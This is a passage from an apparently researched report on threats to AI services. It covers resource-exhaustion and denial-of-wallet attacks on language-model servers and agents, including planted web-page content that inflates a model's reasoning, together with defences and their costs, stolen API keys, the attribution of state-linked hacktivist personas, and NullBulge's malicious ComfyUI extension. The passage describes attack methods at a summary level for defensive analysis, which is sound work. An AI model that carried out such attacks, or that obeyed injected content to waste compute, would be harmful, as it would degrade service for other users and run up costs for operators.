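Engorgio barely changed the wait, which supports the paper's argument that continuous batching protects other users. But LoopLLM and ExtendAttack, two other methods for producing long outputs, caused substantial delays. On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack did more damage than the plain-text memory attack. The claim that earlier attacks are "largely ineffective" is therefore too broad, and batching seems to help only until long answers fill the memory.

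Each test of the memory attack used less than a dollar's worth of tokens, at the prices the team assumed. However, the main tests used a single GPU and the serving program's default settings, with no memory limit per customer. When the team ran a model on more GPUs without strengthening the attack, four GPUs greatly reduced the delays compared with two, and eight largely neutralised the attack. The attack cost about 40% less during busy periods, because ordinary users had already filled much of the memory.

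### Commercial services

None of the recent experiments tried to slow a commercial chatbot for other customers, which would have been unethical and probably illegal. Li and colleagues measured only reply length on commercial models. They saw throughput fall to 1% of normal on servers they controlled. Kumar and colleagues counted reasoning tokens and did not test whether other OpenAI or Anthropic users had to wait.

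The tests used small servers, so they probably exaggerate the danger to a large provider. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, an 8-billion-parameter model ran on four consumer graphics cards and received ten hostile prompts per minute. The server ran out of memory after about 80 prompts. The service slowed considerably even when the researchers limited answers to 256 tokens, and only a limit of 128 kept it stable. Ten answers of 256 tokens per minute is a light load, so a few ordinary users might have overwhelmed the same server. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether a length limit would protect a commercial service.

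A large provider can spread requests over many machines, so an attacker would have to fill memory on a large share of them to affect most users. A smaller attack might still slow one model or one group of servers. Small companies that run open models on a few GPUs have systems much closer to the laboratory setup and probably face the greatest risk of an outage.

Account quotas help less against an attacker who has many accounts. Wang and colleagues suggest limiting the memory that each person or company can use across all their accounts. The provider then has to work out which accounts belong together, for example by checking payment details. Requiring a phone number or payment details would make a large attack more expensive, but it would also shut out some honest users who can't or don't want to provide them.

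In a test of defences by Zhang and colleagues, two of 25 live attack sessions failed because they exceeded a provider's limit on request size. Attacks on companies that build on an API are more likely to work outside experiments than attacks on shared servers. Kumar and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, took their token counts from real commercial services. A large provider's spare capacity also doesn't reduce its customers' bills, and may let them grow faster.

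A hacktivist who wants to cause a public outage can still do it more simply with a flood of ordinary requests, as Anonymous Sudan did to Microsoft. Prompts that use a lot of compute would be more useful to an attacker who has few machines or who wants to harm a particular business without taking it offline.

### The cost of defences to honest users

The simplest defence is to limit the length of answers, but a limit low enough to stop a determined attacker could also cut off long answers that people need, such as a mathematical proof or a large piece of code.

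Li and colleagues tested a gentler approach, in which the server generated a fixed number of tokens for each request, such as 1,024, and then sent the request to the back of the queue. This protected the service from a single attacker. But legitimate requests for long answers also went to the back of the queue and took much longer to finish, and several attackers at once could still congest the queue.

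Detecting hostile requests works less well. Li and colleagues tried to stop answers that repeated the same phrases, but the service still collapsed after several dozen hostile prompts. Checking every answer also reduced throughput from the start. A filter for strange-looking text could catch some Engorgio prompts, but Dong and colleagues found that it also blocked too many normal questions. Such a filter would miss the plain-text prompts in the memory attack because they look like ordinary writing. Kumar and colleagues tested three commercial or open-source filters against OverThink, and none flagged it.

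Kumar and colleagues also used a model to remove irrelevant text from web pages or to paraphrase them before the reasoning model read them. Paraphrasing kept reasoning to at most 1.5 times the normal amount, but accuracy was 40–50%, compared with 60% without an attack. Removing text also stopped one version of the attack but lowered accuracy by as much or more. Against another version, it left most of the extra reasoning in place and reduced accuracy to zero. These figures are very uncertain. Without a defense, accuracy was 100% under attack, higher than with no attack, which suggests that the test was too small to measure accuracy well.

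Spending limits are a better defence against denial of wallet, but an attacker who uses up an agent's budget can stop it from finishing its work, causing an outage instead of a large bill. A fixed budget may also interrupt long legitimate tasks. When Zhang and colleagues limited an agent to 10 cents for each of 24 legitimate tasks, it completed 13. When they allowed up to 16 cents if separate software confirmed that the agent was making progress, it completed 22, and the average cost rose only from 9.9 to 11.3 cents. The result is promising, but it comes from one model, and many real tasks have no milestones that software can check so easily.

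The team also combined limits on prompt size, prompt growth, the number of tool calls and total spending. The combination stopped all 41 recorded attacks, though an attacker who knew the limits could adapt. The check on prompt growth stopped most of the attacks and wrongly stopped only 2 of 1,050 ordinary runs. A fixed limit on consecutive tool calls interrupted all 60 of the longer legitimate tasks, which had 8 to 12 steps, so the team replaced it with a more flexible rule.

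Shortening old tool results was another fairly cheap defence. Keeping them in full raised costs by 21–36% compared with shortening or deleting them. On tasks that depended on earlier results, the agent succeeded in 10 or 11 of 12 attempts with shortened results, depending on the provider, but in only 2 of 12 with the results deleted. Few developers seem to have adopted such protections. The researchers scanned 3,830 public code repositories for tool servers and related software and found signs of at least one of the four kinds of limit in only 71. The rest aren't necessarily unprotected, since some users may set limits elsewhere.

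### Stolen keys and real bills

The largest losses have involved stolen API keys rather than specially designed prompts. Anyone with a key can send requests at the owner's expense, so a thief can run up a bill with ordinary questions.

One victim was METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that an error had disabled the login on one of METR's apps, leaving it open to the internet for several days. An attacker obtained a key from the app and used about $600,000 worth of AI services over three weeks. METR didn't notice at first because its normal experiments also use huge numbers of tokens, which shows that even experts can miss this kind of abuse if they rely on spotting an unusual bill.

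Small companies have less money to absorb such a loss. IBM's *LLMjacking* describes a start-up whose bill jumped from $180 a month to $82,000 in two days. VPN Central's *Stolen Gemini API Key Turned $180 Bill to $82000 in Two Days* reports that, according to the developer, Google, the AI provider, held them responsible for the charges. IBM adds that thieves have sometimes exceeded usage caps, so a cap may not stop every charge in time.

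A bill of that size doesn't require much traffic. At 20 cents per long answer, $82,000 pays for 410,000 answers, or about 2.4 requests per second for two days, which one ordinary computer could send. A DDoS filter that looks for floods might not flag this traffic, especially since each request would carry a valid key.

Criminals can profit from stolen keys by reselling access to expensive models. Gridinsoft's *AI Token Jacking* cites research by Unit 42, a security team at Palo Alto Networks, which found that thieves feed stolen keys into grey-market services within minutes. In one case, the unauthorised use cost the victim nearly $1 million. Gridinsoft advises companies to disable a key as soon as they see signs of misuse and to preserve the logs. Disabling a key over a false alarm would interrupt the company's own service, but waiting for the monthly bill could cost far more.

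None of these accounts attributes the thefts to hacktivists. Thieves who resell access run up the victim's bill as a side effect, whereas a denial-of-wallet attacker would want to make the bill as large as possible. The motive in the METR and start-up cases is less clear, but neither account mentions a political demand or a public claim of responsibility. Hacktivists could also use a stolen key to run up a bill, which might force a small company to shut down its AI service. The method suits them less well when the victim can pay, because outsiders may never learn about the bill unless the victim or the attacker publishes it.

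## Attribution evidence on state-linked hacktivist personas

Some groups that call themselves hacktivists have a government behind them, which may supply money, targets or stolen files. Attacks like those on ChatGPT don't require such support, because a few people can carry them out without it. In 2023 several security firms thought a government was behind Anonymous Sudan. The FBI later concluded that people in Sudan led the group.

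A government can have any of four relations with a hacktivist group:

- Its own officers run the persona, writing the posts and carrying out the attacks.
- It pays or directs people who are not its officers.
- It tolerates the group, meaning that it knows who the members are and leaves them alone.
- It has no dealings with the group, which merely shares its cause.

The relation can change over time, and it may differ between members of the same group.

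### What each kind of evidence is worth

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and internet addresses | Two personas share an operator, or the operator connects from a certain country | Unrelated customers rent from the same companies, and an address does not identify an employer |
| Malware | A persona had access to a state team's tools | Other people can reuse code once they have a copy |
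| Payments | Who keeps the group running | The person who pays may not choose the targets |
| Timing | The persona knew about an operation before outsiders did | Coincidences are common if a group attacks every week |
| Intercepted or seized messages | Who gives orders and whether others obey | Hackers also boast in private |
| Defectors and arrested members | How the group works from the inside | They have reasons to shift the blame |

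Toleration is the hardest relationship to prove because investigators must show that the authorities knew about a group and chose to do nothing.

Timing is most useful when it involves something outsiders could not have known. *A bear in wolf's clothing*, a report by the Australian security firm CyberCX, cites research on three pro-Russian personas that published files stolen by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, within 24 hours of the break-ins. The personas therefore almost certainly had a link to the GRU, but the timing can't show whether GRU officers ran the channels or passed the files to whoever did.

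CyberCX also cites leaked American intelligence about a pro-Russian group called Zarya. The group had reportedly broken into a Canadian gas pipeline's systems and was waiting for instructions from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Messages between hackers and their handlers are probably the best evidence of state direction, although hackers can exaggerate to a handler as easily as to the public.

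### The 2023 case for a Russian front

Killnet is a collective of pro-Russian hacktivist groups that attacks countries supporting Ukraine. Anonymous Sudan opened its Telegram channel on January 18, 2023, declared its support for Killnet a week later, and announced on February 20 that it had joined. The security firm Trustwave lists attacks that the two jointly claimed against Germany's foreign intelligence service, PayPal and the Israeli security company Radware. Trustwave thought Anonymous Sudan was quite likely a Killnet project.

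The best-known version of the theory came from Sweden, where Truesec's *What Is Anonymous Sudan?* described the group as most likely part of a Russian operation to obstruct Sweden's application to join NATO, which needed Turkey's approval. In January 2023 a far-right activist burned a Koran outside the Turkish embassy in Stockholm, and Anonymous Sudan gave this as its reason for attacking Swedish airports, hospitals and banks. Mattias Wåhlén, who led Truesec's investigation, thought the attackers really wanted to inflame tensions with Swedish Muslims and encourage Turkey to keep withholding approval. He told Fortune (2023) that the group's Islamic image also helped Russia present itself as a friend of Muslims.

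The analysts had several reasons for suspecting Russia:

- The group's Telegram profile gave its language as Russian and its location as Russia. Its first post in Arabic came more than a month after the channel opened, when researchers had already begun to doubt its story.
- Every country it had attacked supported Ukraine, according to Trustwave.
- It seemed to have a lot of money. Insurance Journal's *Posing as Islamists, Russian Hackers Take Aim at Sweden* (2023) reports that it rented 61 servers in Germany from an IBM division. CyberCX estimated that its proxies alone cost at least 4,000 Australian dollars a month.
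- It kept regular hours and named targets only as it attacked them, whereas most grassroots groups discuss their plans semi-publicly.

Analysts drew different conclusions from this evidence. Truesec could not tell whether the group's members were government employees or independent supporters of Russia. Katarzyna Zysk, a professor at the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, concluded that Russian intelligence controlled or guided the group. CyberCX saw only a "real chance" (40–55% on its scale) of a link to the Russian state, but had high confidence that the group was unlikely to have any geographical link to Sudan.

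Anonymous Sudan denied working for Russia and wrote that it was helping Russian hackers "because they helped us before". Axios's December 2023 coverage of the attacks on ChatGPT still mentioned the theory that the group worked for Russia.

### Which inferences failed

Peterson addressed the theory in a footnote to the FBI affidavit of March 2024. The investigation indicated that people in Sudan, including Ahmed Omer, led the group, although the group might share Killnet's ideology and sometimes appeared to act in concert with it. This conclusion rests on servers, account records and a reported admission, which are much more direct evidence than anything the analysts had in 2023. CrowdStrike called the charges strong evidence that the group was not a government front, but the company had helped the Justice Department with the case, so its view isn't independent.

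The analysts correctly identified the rented servers but drew the wrong conclusion from their cost. CyberCX thought the spending was especially suspicious for a group from Sudan, where it put average household income at $460 a year. The page it cites for that figure appears to be about South Sudan, a separate country. In any case, a national average is weak evidence of what two particular programmers can afford.

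The group could also have paid its bills by selling attacks. CyberCX knew that Skynet's top tier was advertised at $14,000 for 30 days, but used the price only to estimate what such equipment costs. It treated Skynet as a service that Anonymous Sudan was promoting, whereas prosecutors say the tool was the group's own. CyberCX estimated that the proxies would have cost about US$2,700 a month. Two customers on the $1,700 monthly plan that the group advertised that November would have covered that cost.

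The estimate may have been too high. CyberCX could tie only 27% of the attacking addresses to likely paid proxy networks, though it was almost certain the true share was higher. Amazon's staff later described the proxies as open ones, which are free to use. The two companies examined different attacks, and the group may have changed its methods between them.

The profile listing Russia as its location was a poor clue because someone posing as Sudanese would have had little reason to list it. Writing in Russian was also weak evidence, since a Sudanese group that wanted Killnet's followers might well have done so. The switch to Arabic doesn't help either, because both an impostor and a real Sudanese group could have responded to doubts that way.

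The choice of targets was also ambiguous. Most Western governments support Ukraine, so almost any campaign against the West would hit the same targets. Later attacks on Kenya and Chad fitted Sudanese nationalism much better, but the analysts could not have known about them in early 2023.

The group's working hours did not settle the question either. It claimed no attacks between 22:00 and 06:00 Universal Time, which is night in both Khartoum and Moscow, and CyberCX acknowledged that the pattern fitted both places.

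Agreement among several reports may have made the theory look stronger than it was. CyberCX took some of its evidence from Truesec, including the 61 servers and the fact that a prominent Anonymous account had disowned Anonymous Sudan. But CyberCX correctly judged that Anonymous Sudan was an individual or a small, coordinated group, that it wanted publicity, and that it might be using rented cloud servers to generate its traffic.

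Corrections have also been slow to spread. In June 2026, the Alliance for Securing Democracy's incident database entry on the Swedish attacks, *Russian hackers posing as Islamic activists target Sweden*, still listed Russia as the threat actor.

### What remains open about Killnet

The FBI's finding about who led Anonymous Sudan does not rule out cooperation with Russians. The group did not explain how Russian hackers had helped it, and their joint claims do not show whether they shared tools or only publicity. Some of their announcements may have been bluster. In June 2023 Killnet and its allies said they would attack Western banks together with REvil, an extortion gang, but CyberCX found no confirmation on REvil's channels.

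Much of the help may have gone from Anonymous Sudan to Killnet. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found that Anonymous Sudan carried out most of the DDoS attacks that the Killnet collective claimed in 2023 and seemed to have increased its capabilities, Computer Weekly reported. This makes it less likely that Anonymous Sudan depended on Killnet for its attack tool.

A Russian official could still have suggested targets through Killnet, perhaps without the brothers knowing. CyberCX considered it highly likely that some of Killnet's members had links to the Russian state. But there is no public evidence that this happened with Anonymous Sudan, and US investigators found no sign of outside funding. The evidence best fits a shared cause and a loose alliance.

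### Cyber Army of Russia Reborn

American officials have made much more specific allegations about two other groups, Cyber Army of Russia Reborn (CARR) and NoName057(16). In December 2025 they announced two indictments of Victoria Dubranova, a Ukrainian whom they accuse of working for both. She pleaded not guilty in both cases. The court scheduled trials for February and April 2026, but no verdict appears to be public.

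The US Justice Department's *Justice Department Announces Actions to Combat Two Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Criminal Hacking* states that the GRU "founded, funded, and directed" CARR. The public version of the indictment, *United States of America v. Victoria Eduardovna Dubranova* (2025), filed in the US District Court for the Central District of California, is more cautious. It links the online name Cyber_1ce_Killer to "at least one" GRU officer and alleges that members believed the name's user was a Russian government agent. Members could have been mistaken, but the user's alleged actions support their belief.

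From March 2022 this person emailed at least six people asking them to promote CARR's claims, and later created its Instagram, Twitter and YouTube accounts. In December 2023 the user told members that a payment for their DDoS-for-hire account was on its way, and in February 2024 ordered them not to use the service without a command. If the messages are genuine, the payment and the order together are good evidence of direction.

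In March 2024 the user Cyber_1ce_Killer told a CARR member that the alleged sponsor would stop funding DDoS attacks because they did no damage. The user wanted CARR to destroy the enemy's information systems instead.

The group kept attacking websites anyway. In April a member arranged a payment in roubles to a DDoS-for-hire service, and in May members allegedly attacked American nuclear regulatory websites. So the GRU officer, if that is who it was, did not fully control the group. It is less clear when the funding ended, because a December 2025 advisory from CISA and its partners says suspected GRU officers probably paid for CARR's DDoS tools until at least September 2024.

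CISA and its partners believe CARR's administrators then became unhappy with the GRU's support. They set up a new group, Z-Pentest, with an administrator from NoName057(16) and without the GRU. Prosecutors treat Z-Pentest as another name for CARR, which hides this possible change in the group's relationship with the state.

The indictment also describes contacts with the FSB. In November 2024 a CARR member allegedly told Dubranova that the agency had approved a travel document to help her reach Russia through Belarus. If that was true, at least one Russian agency was helping the group's members rather than just tolerating them.

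Judging by the indictment, CARR looks more like a group of volunteers, some of them minors, whom a GRU officer paid and tried to direct, than like the Sandworm front ENISA described.

### NoName057(16) and the scale of state involvement

The Justice Department calls CARR "state-sponsored" and NoName057(16) "state-sanctioned", although the state allegedly played a larger part in NoName's daily work. CISA and its partners assess that NoName was a covert project of the Center for the Study and Network Monitoring of the Youth Environment (CISM), an organisation that Russia's president ordered to be set up in 2018. CISM executives and employees allegedly developed the DDoSia program, paid for the servers, ran Telegram channels and chose targets. Lawfare's *Dumb and Dumber* calls both groups "state-backed", which does not distinguish between these different arrangements.

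The advisory omits the messages and payment records behind these conclusions, so outsiders can check less of the case against CISM than of the case against Cyber_1ce_Killer. SecurityWeek reports that the second indictment attributes more than 1,500 DDoS attacks to NoName.

Derbyshire and colleagues suspected that NoName's open alignment with Moscow reflected a deeper connection, and they seem to have been right. But analysts who applied the same reasoning to Anonymous Sudan, which was also openly pro-Russian, reached the wrong conclusion.

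CISA and its partners say most pro-Russian groups consist of supporters without direct government ties. However, NoName alone made most of the hacktivist claims ENISA counted in the EU. If the American allegations of state backing are correct, a small minority of state-backed groups accounts for most of the attacks claimed there.

The charges did not stop NoName from recruiting. *Russian hackers attack Europe for the Motherland in crypto fueled Great Patriotic* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the group had launched "Patriotic Online Games", which offered Russians cryptocurrency for attacking European targets.

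### Handala and CyberAv3ngers

Handala presents itself as a pro-Palestinian hacktivist group. The US Justice Department's *Justice Department Disrupts Iranian Cyber Enabled Psychological Operations* alleges that Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security (MOIS) uses it as a front. The department announced the seizure of four websites on March 19, 2026, about three weeks after the war with Iran began.

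The FBI found that the four sites were connected through shared leak sites, Iranian internet addresses and a common "playbook" of destructive attacks followed by publicity. This links Handala to an older persona that had claimed thefts from the Albanian government in 2022. The addresses point to Iran but not to a particular ministry, and others could copy the playbook. SecurityWeek reports that security researchers already widely regarded Handala as a cover for Void Manticore, a team they believed worked for the MOIS. Their view supports the allegation, though it may depend partly on the same technical evidence.

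Handala can do more than flood websites. On March 11 it claimed an attack that wiped thousands of systems at Stryker, an American medical technology company. It also published the names of about 190 people whom it linked to Israel's army or government, and someone used an email account in its name to send death threats to Iranian dissidents. After the U.S. seized its websites, Handala had a site running again the next day, according to CP24's *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains* (2026).

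American officials attribute CyberAv3ngers to another part of the Iranian state, the cyber command of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). The US Treasury sanctioned six of the command's officials in February 2024 over the group's attacks on industrial controllers. This attribution does not establish who posted the May 2026 claim against OpenAI under a similar name.

### Threats to AI data centres during the war with Iran

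The most explicit wartime threat against an AI company came from the IRGC itself, not from a persona. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI's $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that in early April 2026 the IRGC released a video threatening "complete and utter annihilation" of Stargate, OpenAI's $30 billion data centre in Abu Dhabi. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens 'complete and utter annihilation' of OpenAI's $30B Stargate AI data*, the IRGC's spokesman said it would retaliate if the United States damaged Iran's power infrastructure.

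The IRGC threatened Stargate with a military strike rather than a cyberattack, and it had already hit commercial data centres in the war, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026). It had good reason to make the threat in its own name, because a threat can deter the United States only if US officials know who is making it. A hacktivist persona is more useful when a government wants to do damage and deny responsibility.

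Hacktivist personas that claimed attacks on AI services during the war include the 313 Team, which named Microsoft 365 Copilot as a target, and Cyber Av3ngers, which named OpenAI. Little evidence supports either claim. The 313 Team's sympathy for Iran does not show that the Iranian government runs or pays it.

### What a persona can hide from an AI company

An AI company that sees only a boastful Telegram channel may prepare for a few hours of downtime. Stryker's experience shows that this could be badly inadequate if a state team is behind the channel. Such a team doesn't need to make money from each attack and can spend months getting into a network. It can also break in itself and leave the publicity to a persona, as the GRU seems to have done with the files that pro-Russian channels published. A company should therefore investigate a credible sample of stolen files even if the group that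 posts it has exaggerated before.

However, state-supported groups are not always skilled. CISA and its partners describe pro-Russian groups, including CARR and NoName, as having limited technical knowledge and sometimes misidentifying their victims. Prosecutors allege that CARR members still spoiled more than 2,000 pounds of meat and caused an ammonia leak at a plant in California. The group could do this partly because many industrial systems had weak passwords or none.

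During an attack, a company can rarely find out who is behind a persona, so it should respond to the access the attackers have shown they have. Attribution matters more when the company has to decide whether to pay a ransom. The US Treasury has sanctioned two CARR members, for example, so paying that group could be illegal.

Attribution also affects whether police can stop the attacks. Russia is unlikely to hand over its intelligence officers, so the theory that Anonymous Sudan was a Russian front implied that arrests had little chance of success. But the group fell silent after authorities detained two brothers from Sudan.

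## NullBulge's intrusions into AI tools and Disney

NullBulge was apparently the persona of one man rather than a government. It claimed to be a Russia-based group protecting artists from AI, but Ryan Kramer, a 25-year-old Californian, admitted in a 2025 plea agreement that he had only pretended to belong to the group, which American prosecutors call fake. Kramer hid malware in a program for making AI art and used it to copy about 1.1 terabytes of Disney's internal messages. Because he pleaded guilty, the main facts are better established than those in the case against Anonymous Sudan, although his admissions cover only part of what security firms attribute to NullBulge.

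### The ComfyUI extension

ComfyUI is a free program for generating images with AI models such as Stable Diffusion. Anyone can write an extension for it, called a custom node. In 2024 someone using the name AppleBotzz offered a custom node called ComfyUI_LLMVISION, which connected ComfyUI to the language models GPT-4, from OpenAI, and Claude 3, from Anthropic.

vpnMentor's *ComfyUI Users Targeted by Malicious Custom Node* (2024) describes how the theft worked. When a user installed the extension, it also installed two packages that looked like the standard software for connecting to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both were altered copies that AppleBotzz had uploaded. They collected browser passwords, card details and browsing histories and sent them to the attacker through the chat service Discord. Further code could steal cryptocurrency wallets, take screenshots and copy files that contained certain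 keywords. A Reddit user exposed the extension after installing it and then noticing a wave of attempted logins to their own accounts.

By June 9, 2024, the extension's GitHub page carried a notice that NullBulge had compromised it. The notice advised people to think twice about releasing AI tools from such a poorly secured account, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Target AI Users With Malicious Stable Diffusion Tool on GitHub*. SentinelLABS's *NullBulge*, a security firm's technical report from that July, found that the project had never contained a harmless version, although the notice implied that NullBulge had hijacked an honest developer's work. SentinelLABS thought NullBulge probably controlled the AppleBotzz identity but could not confirm it.

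Kramer's plea makes that more likely. He admitted posting a malicious program on GitHub and elsewhere in early 2024. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee's Computer* does not name the program, describing it only as software presented as a tool for creating AI art. 404 Media identifies it as the ComfyUI extension. That is probably right, but NullBulge was also distributing other malicious downloads, and Dazed reports that NullBulge hinted at having gained access to Disney through a video game add-on.

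Two of the other traps were AI tools on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code. NullBulge also spread infected add-ons for BeamNG, a driving game. SentinelLABS found that these installed AsyncRAT or XWorm, two common programs for controlling someone else's computer. NullBulge then infected some victims with ransomware, which locks files until the owner pays. It built the ransomware with a leaked kit from the criminal gang LockBit and changed little besides the settings and the ransom note. SentinelLABS rated the group as low-skilled.

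### Why a poisoned add-on works

Installing an add-on means running a stranger's program, usually with the same access to the computer that the user has. The program can read the user's files and much of what the browser has saved, including session cookies, the small files that keep someone logged in to a website. A thief who copies a valid cookie may not need the password or the code from the user's phone.

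Careful users can miss the danger because the add-on often does what it promises. The program the Disney employee installed did make images. Reading the ComfyUI extension's code would not have exposed the malicious part, because the attacker had hidden it in the packages the extension required. People who experiment with AI also install many such tools, often within days of their release and before anyone has reviewed them. Staff at AI companies try the same kinds of software, so the method could work against them too.

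### From a home computer to Disney's Slack

The employee, Matthew Van Andel, installed the program on his home computer in February 2024, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A Disney Worker Downloaded an AI Tool* (2025). Prosecutors date the download to April and May. The later dates fit the ComfyUI extension better, since Anthropic did not release Claude 3 until March.

Kramer got into the password manager where Van Andel kept personal and work logins. He then opened Van Andel's account on Slack, the messaging service that Disney staff used, and in May downloaded the contents of thousands of channels. NullBulge began hinting at the theft in June. In *Hacker group claims it leaked internal Disney Slack messages over AI concerns*, Maruf (2024) reported for CNN that the group had posted what looked like visitor and revenue data from Disneyland Paris. It then posted artwork files from the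 cartoon *DuckTales*.

The hacker then threatened Van Andel. DigitPatrox's *Hacker ‘NullBulge’ pleads guilty to stealing Disney’s Slack data* quotes the plea agreement, which says that on July 8 the hacker sent a message asking for his "cooperation" and warning that the data would go public if he contacted anyone. Van Andel told the Journal that he first noticed a message on July 11 and almost deleted it as a scam. The hacker later complained that one message had gone to spam and another to the trash, so Van Andel may never have read the first threat. Van Andel called Disney's security team, which confirmed that someone had broken into his Slack account.

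Kramer sent a final email on July 12 and released the files that day. They included more than 44 million messages, customer information, employees' passport numbers and revenue figures. NullBulge's post gave the total as 1.1 tebibytes, or about 1.2 terabytes, which probably explains why press reports gave either 1.1 or 1.2 terabytes.

Kramer also published Van Andel's medical and bank records and every login in his password manager. Strangers used the logins to take over Van Andel's social media and his children's gaming accounts. Disney fired him soon afterwards, saying that an examination of his work computer had found misconduct, which he denies.

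NullBulge had claimed to reporters that Van Andel was its "inside man" at Disney and had gotten cold feet. Prosecutors describe him as a victim who downloaded a malicious file, and nothing in their account supports NullBulge's claim.

Disney itself seems to have suffered less. It said in August that it did not expect a material effect on its finances. Lake (2024), in *Disney says most of its business will stop using Slack*, reported that the company was also dropping Slack. But Kramer had used a real employee's account rather than a flaw in Slack, so a replacement with the same access rules would have had the same weakness.

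Kramer pleaded guilty to accessing a computer to obtain information and to threatening to damage a protected computer, charges that each carry up to five years in prison. MyNewsLA reported that a judge sentenced him to one year and three months. Hoodline's *Santa Clarita Man Sentenced For Disney Slack Hack* (2026) gives the sentencing date as May 15, 2026. In the same federal district, a man who took part in the 2011 intrusion at Sony Pictures received a similar sentence of a year and a day, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Member Of LulzSec Hacking Group Sentenced To Over Year In Federal Prison*.

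### Checks that could have stopped each step

| Step | Check | Main weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the extension | Scanning the code and everything it installs | Users can get extensions from sites that don't scan them |
| Running it | A sandbox, which keeps a program away from personal files | The add-on can still misuse any key the user gives it |
| Opening the password manager | A second login factor on a separate device | Malware can wait until the owner has logged in |
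| Entering Slack | Accepting only computers that the company manages | Staff can't work from their own devices |
| Copying the messages | Access to fewer channels, and alerts for bulk downloads | A thief can take less or go slowly |

Checks on Disney's side look the most reliable because they would have worked even after an employee made a mistake. One account could reach thousands of channels, and the download stood out from normal use because it would have taken more than a day at 100 megabits per second. There is no public sign that Disney noticed it in May.

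Van Andel's antivirus program missed the malware, though a second one found it almost immediately. He had also not turned on two-factor authentication for his password manager, 1Password. Because 1Password supplied the second factor for many of his other accounts, anyone who got into it could get into those as well. Two-factor authentication might only have delayed the theft. A 1Password spokesman told the Journal that an attacker has "nearly unrestricted access" once a program that records keystrokes is on a computer.

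ComfyUI's developers started planning automatic scans after the LLMVISION case. In January 2025 ComfyUI (2025) announced limits on disguised code and on extensions that install other software while running. It also planned to verify authors, test a sandbox and let users disable malicious extensions remotely. But some of the limits would take up to six months to apply in full, and one reader objected that dangerous extensions would stay available in the meantime. The developers were still asking users whether they needed a policy on custom-made packages, where LLMVISION had hidden.

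The scans caught a later attack, but only after people had installed the malware. *Upscaler-4K Malicious Node Pack Post Mortem*, published by ComfyUI, describes two malicious extensions that appeared in ComfyUI's official catalogue between October 17 and 19, 2025. A scanner flagged them on October 21, a maintainer confirmed the malware that evening, and the team banned them. Users had already downloaded the extensions 790 times.

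### The case for a real anti-AI motive

NullBulge said AI-generated art harmed the creative industry, and on its website it also opposed cryptocurrency and theft from artists, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. It told CNN that it had chosen Disney because of the company's artist contracts, "its approach to AI" and its disregard for consumers. Los Angeles Times' *Hacker group says it leaked Disney data* (2024) notes that Hollywood's unions had recently fought for limits on AI.

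Some of NullBulge's conduct fits those views. Several of its traps targeted people who used AI tools, and it put its name on the ComfyUI extension. It also released Disney's messages for free, though a thief interested only in money could have tried to sell them. The quoted threats include no specific sum, and the U.S. Attorney's Office mentions no demand for money.

Each of these points has another explanation. The notice on GitHub did NullBulge little harm if the Reddit user had already exposed the extension. AI hobbyists would attract any thief because many have powerful computers and paid accounts. Kramer may have released the data because he had threatened to and Van Andel had not answered.

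### The case for a pretext

SentinelLABS reported that NullBulge sold stolen OpenAI API keys. This is the hardest fact to reconcile with the group's cause, because buyers could use the keys to run more AI. NullBulge also sold stolen login data on a criminal forum. The group said it opposed cryptocurrency, but SentinelLABS lists an address for receiving the cryptocurrency Monero among its traces. The address alone does not show that anyone paid the group.

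NullBulge also attacked a much broader range of people than it admitted. CPO Magazine reports that the group claimed to attack only those who promoted cryptocurrency or AI art or who stole from artists. Its victims included players of a driving game, who had done none of these things. Publishing Van Andel's medical records did not help artists either, and the Journal reports that the hacker ran up bills on Van Andel's credit cards.

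The prosecutors' account also undermines NullBulge's explanation for choosing Disney. Kramer put his program where anyone could download it, and at least two people besides the Disney employee did. He could hardly have known that someone from Disney would download it, so the complaint about Disney's use of AI looks like a reason he found after getting in. When NullBulge announced the leak on a hacking forum, it advertised unreleased projects, code and logins rather than anything about AI or artists' pay.

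NullBulge told CNN that it had made no demands because Disney would have locked it out, and that in a duel "you better fire first". It may have made no demands of Disney itself, but Kramer had been threatening the company's employee for days. SecurityWeek's *Man Admits Hacking Disney and Leaking Data Disguised as Hacktivist* calls the threats attempted extortion. Kramer may have wanted money or further access to Disney's systems. He does not ask Disney to change its policy on AI in any quoted message.

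Some people doubted from the start that NullBulge was acting for artists' rights. In ImmuniWeb's *Understanding NullBulge, the New AI-Fighting 'Hacktivist' Group* (2024), the security firm's chief executive, Ilia Kolochenko, argued that hacktivists were very unlikely to run an operation of that size for such a cause and that the data might be used for blackmail. PetaPixel's *Hacktivist Group Leaks Disney’s Slack Channels Over its Stance on AI Images* (2024) cites an expert who suggested that the cause was a "smokescreen" to hide who the hackers were. Kolochenko was nearly right about blackmail, although Kramer threatened an employee rather than the company. His argument about the operation's size was weak, because one person with common malware was able to carry it out.

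NullBulge's claim to be Russian appears to have been false, but it persisted. WatchGuard's *Ransomware*, a security firm's catalogue entry, lists Russia as NullBulge's country of origin. By early 2025, researchers had told the Journal that NullBulge was most likely a single American.

The evidence fits crime with a political cover better than sincere protest, though Kramer may still have disliked AI art. The prosecutors' statement does not discuss his motive or mention the ransomware or the sale of keys. That part of the case against NullBulge's sincerity therefore depends on SentinelLABS, and someone other than Kramer could have been involved in those activities.

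### Other intrusions in the name of opposing AI

There appears to have been no confirmed intrusion since the start of 2025 in which the attackers cited opposition to AI as their reason. NullBulge had claimed a few other victims, including an American non-profit, a company working on AI and cryptocurrency, and a streamer in India, but WatchGuard recorded no activity after those claims. The January 2025 claim against ChatGPT over its alleged military use concerned an outage rather than a break-in and had little supporting evidence.

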